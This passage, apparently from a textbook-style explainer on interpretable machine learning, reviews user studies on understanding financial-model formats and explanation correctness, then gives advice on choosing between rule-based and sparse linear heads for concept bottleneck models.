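A more recent study compared ways of presenting a financial model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed people four forms: an equation that multiplies features, a "directional" rule and two versions based on points. With every form, 92–100% of answers correctly identified how a given feature affected the prediction. Preferences differed by profession:

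| Form preferred in practice | Finance and risk specialists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Either point-based version | 29% | 72% |
| Equation | 14% | 10% |

AI researchers, who choose the heads of most concept bottleneck models, may therefore be poor judges of what other users will find convenient. The comprehension question was too easy to show differences between the four forms. It also asked about one feature at a time, so it didn't test whether people could combine several. The participants didn't know how accurate each form was.

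People can predict a model's answers without being able to state its rule, and vice versa. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people saw explanations of an AI system's decisions and then predicted its output. Among those who received fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In another group, whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but nine of them predicted fewer than 80% of the outputs correctly.

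### What this means for choosing a head

The psychology experiments give no reason to think people generally find weighted sums easier than rules. They also don't show that rules are always easier, because the result changes with the features, the number of typical cases and the instructions. The choice should depend on the task and what the user has to do.

If a class depends on an exact combination of two or three concepts, a short rule is probably better. It can express an exclusive-or, and people can check it in a few steps. If many concepts each provide some evidence, a sparse linear head is more suitable, because the equivalent rule could be very long. For example, a linear head can express "at least five of ten symptoms" with ten equal weights and a cutoff, but a rule written with only "and" and "or" has to list 252 combinations of five symptoms.

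A linear head suits users who correct concepts, because they can tell in advance what each correction will do. The weights alone can mislead someone who wants to know what is typical of a class. In the email example, listing each concept's frequency in the class beside its weight would have exposed the reversed sign.

Designers can test how well users follow a head by showing them a case, changing one or two concepts and asking for the new class. They should also include cases where the concepts are right but the head is wrong, since finding those is the main purpose of an audit. Asking users which display they prefer does not replace either test.
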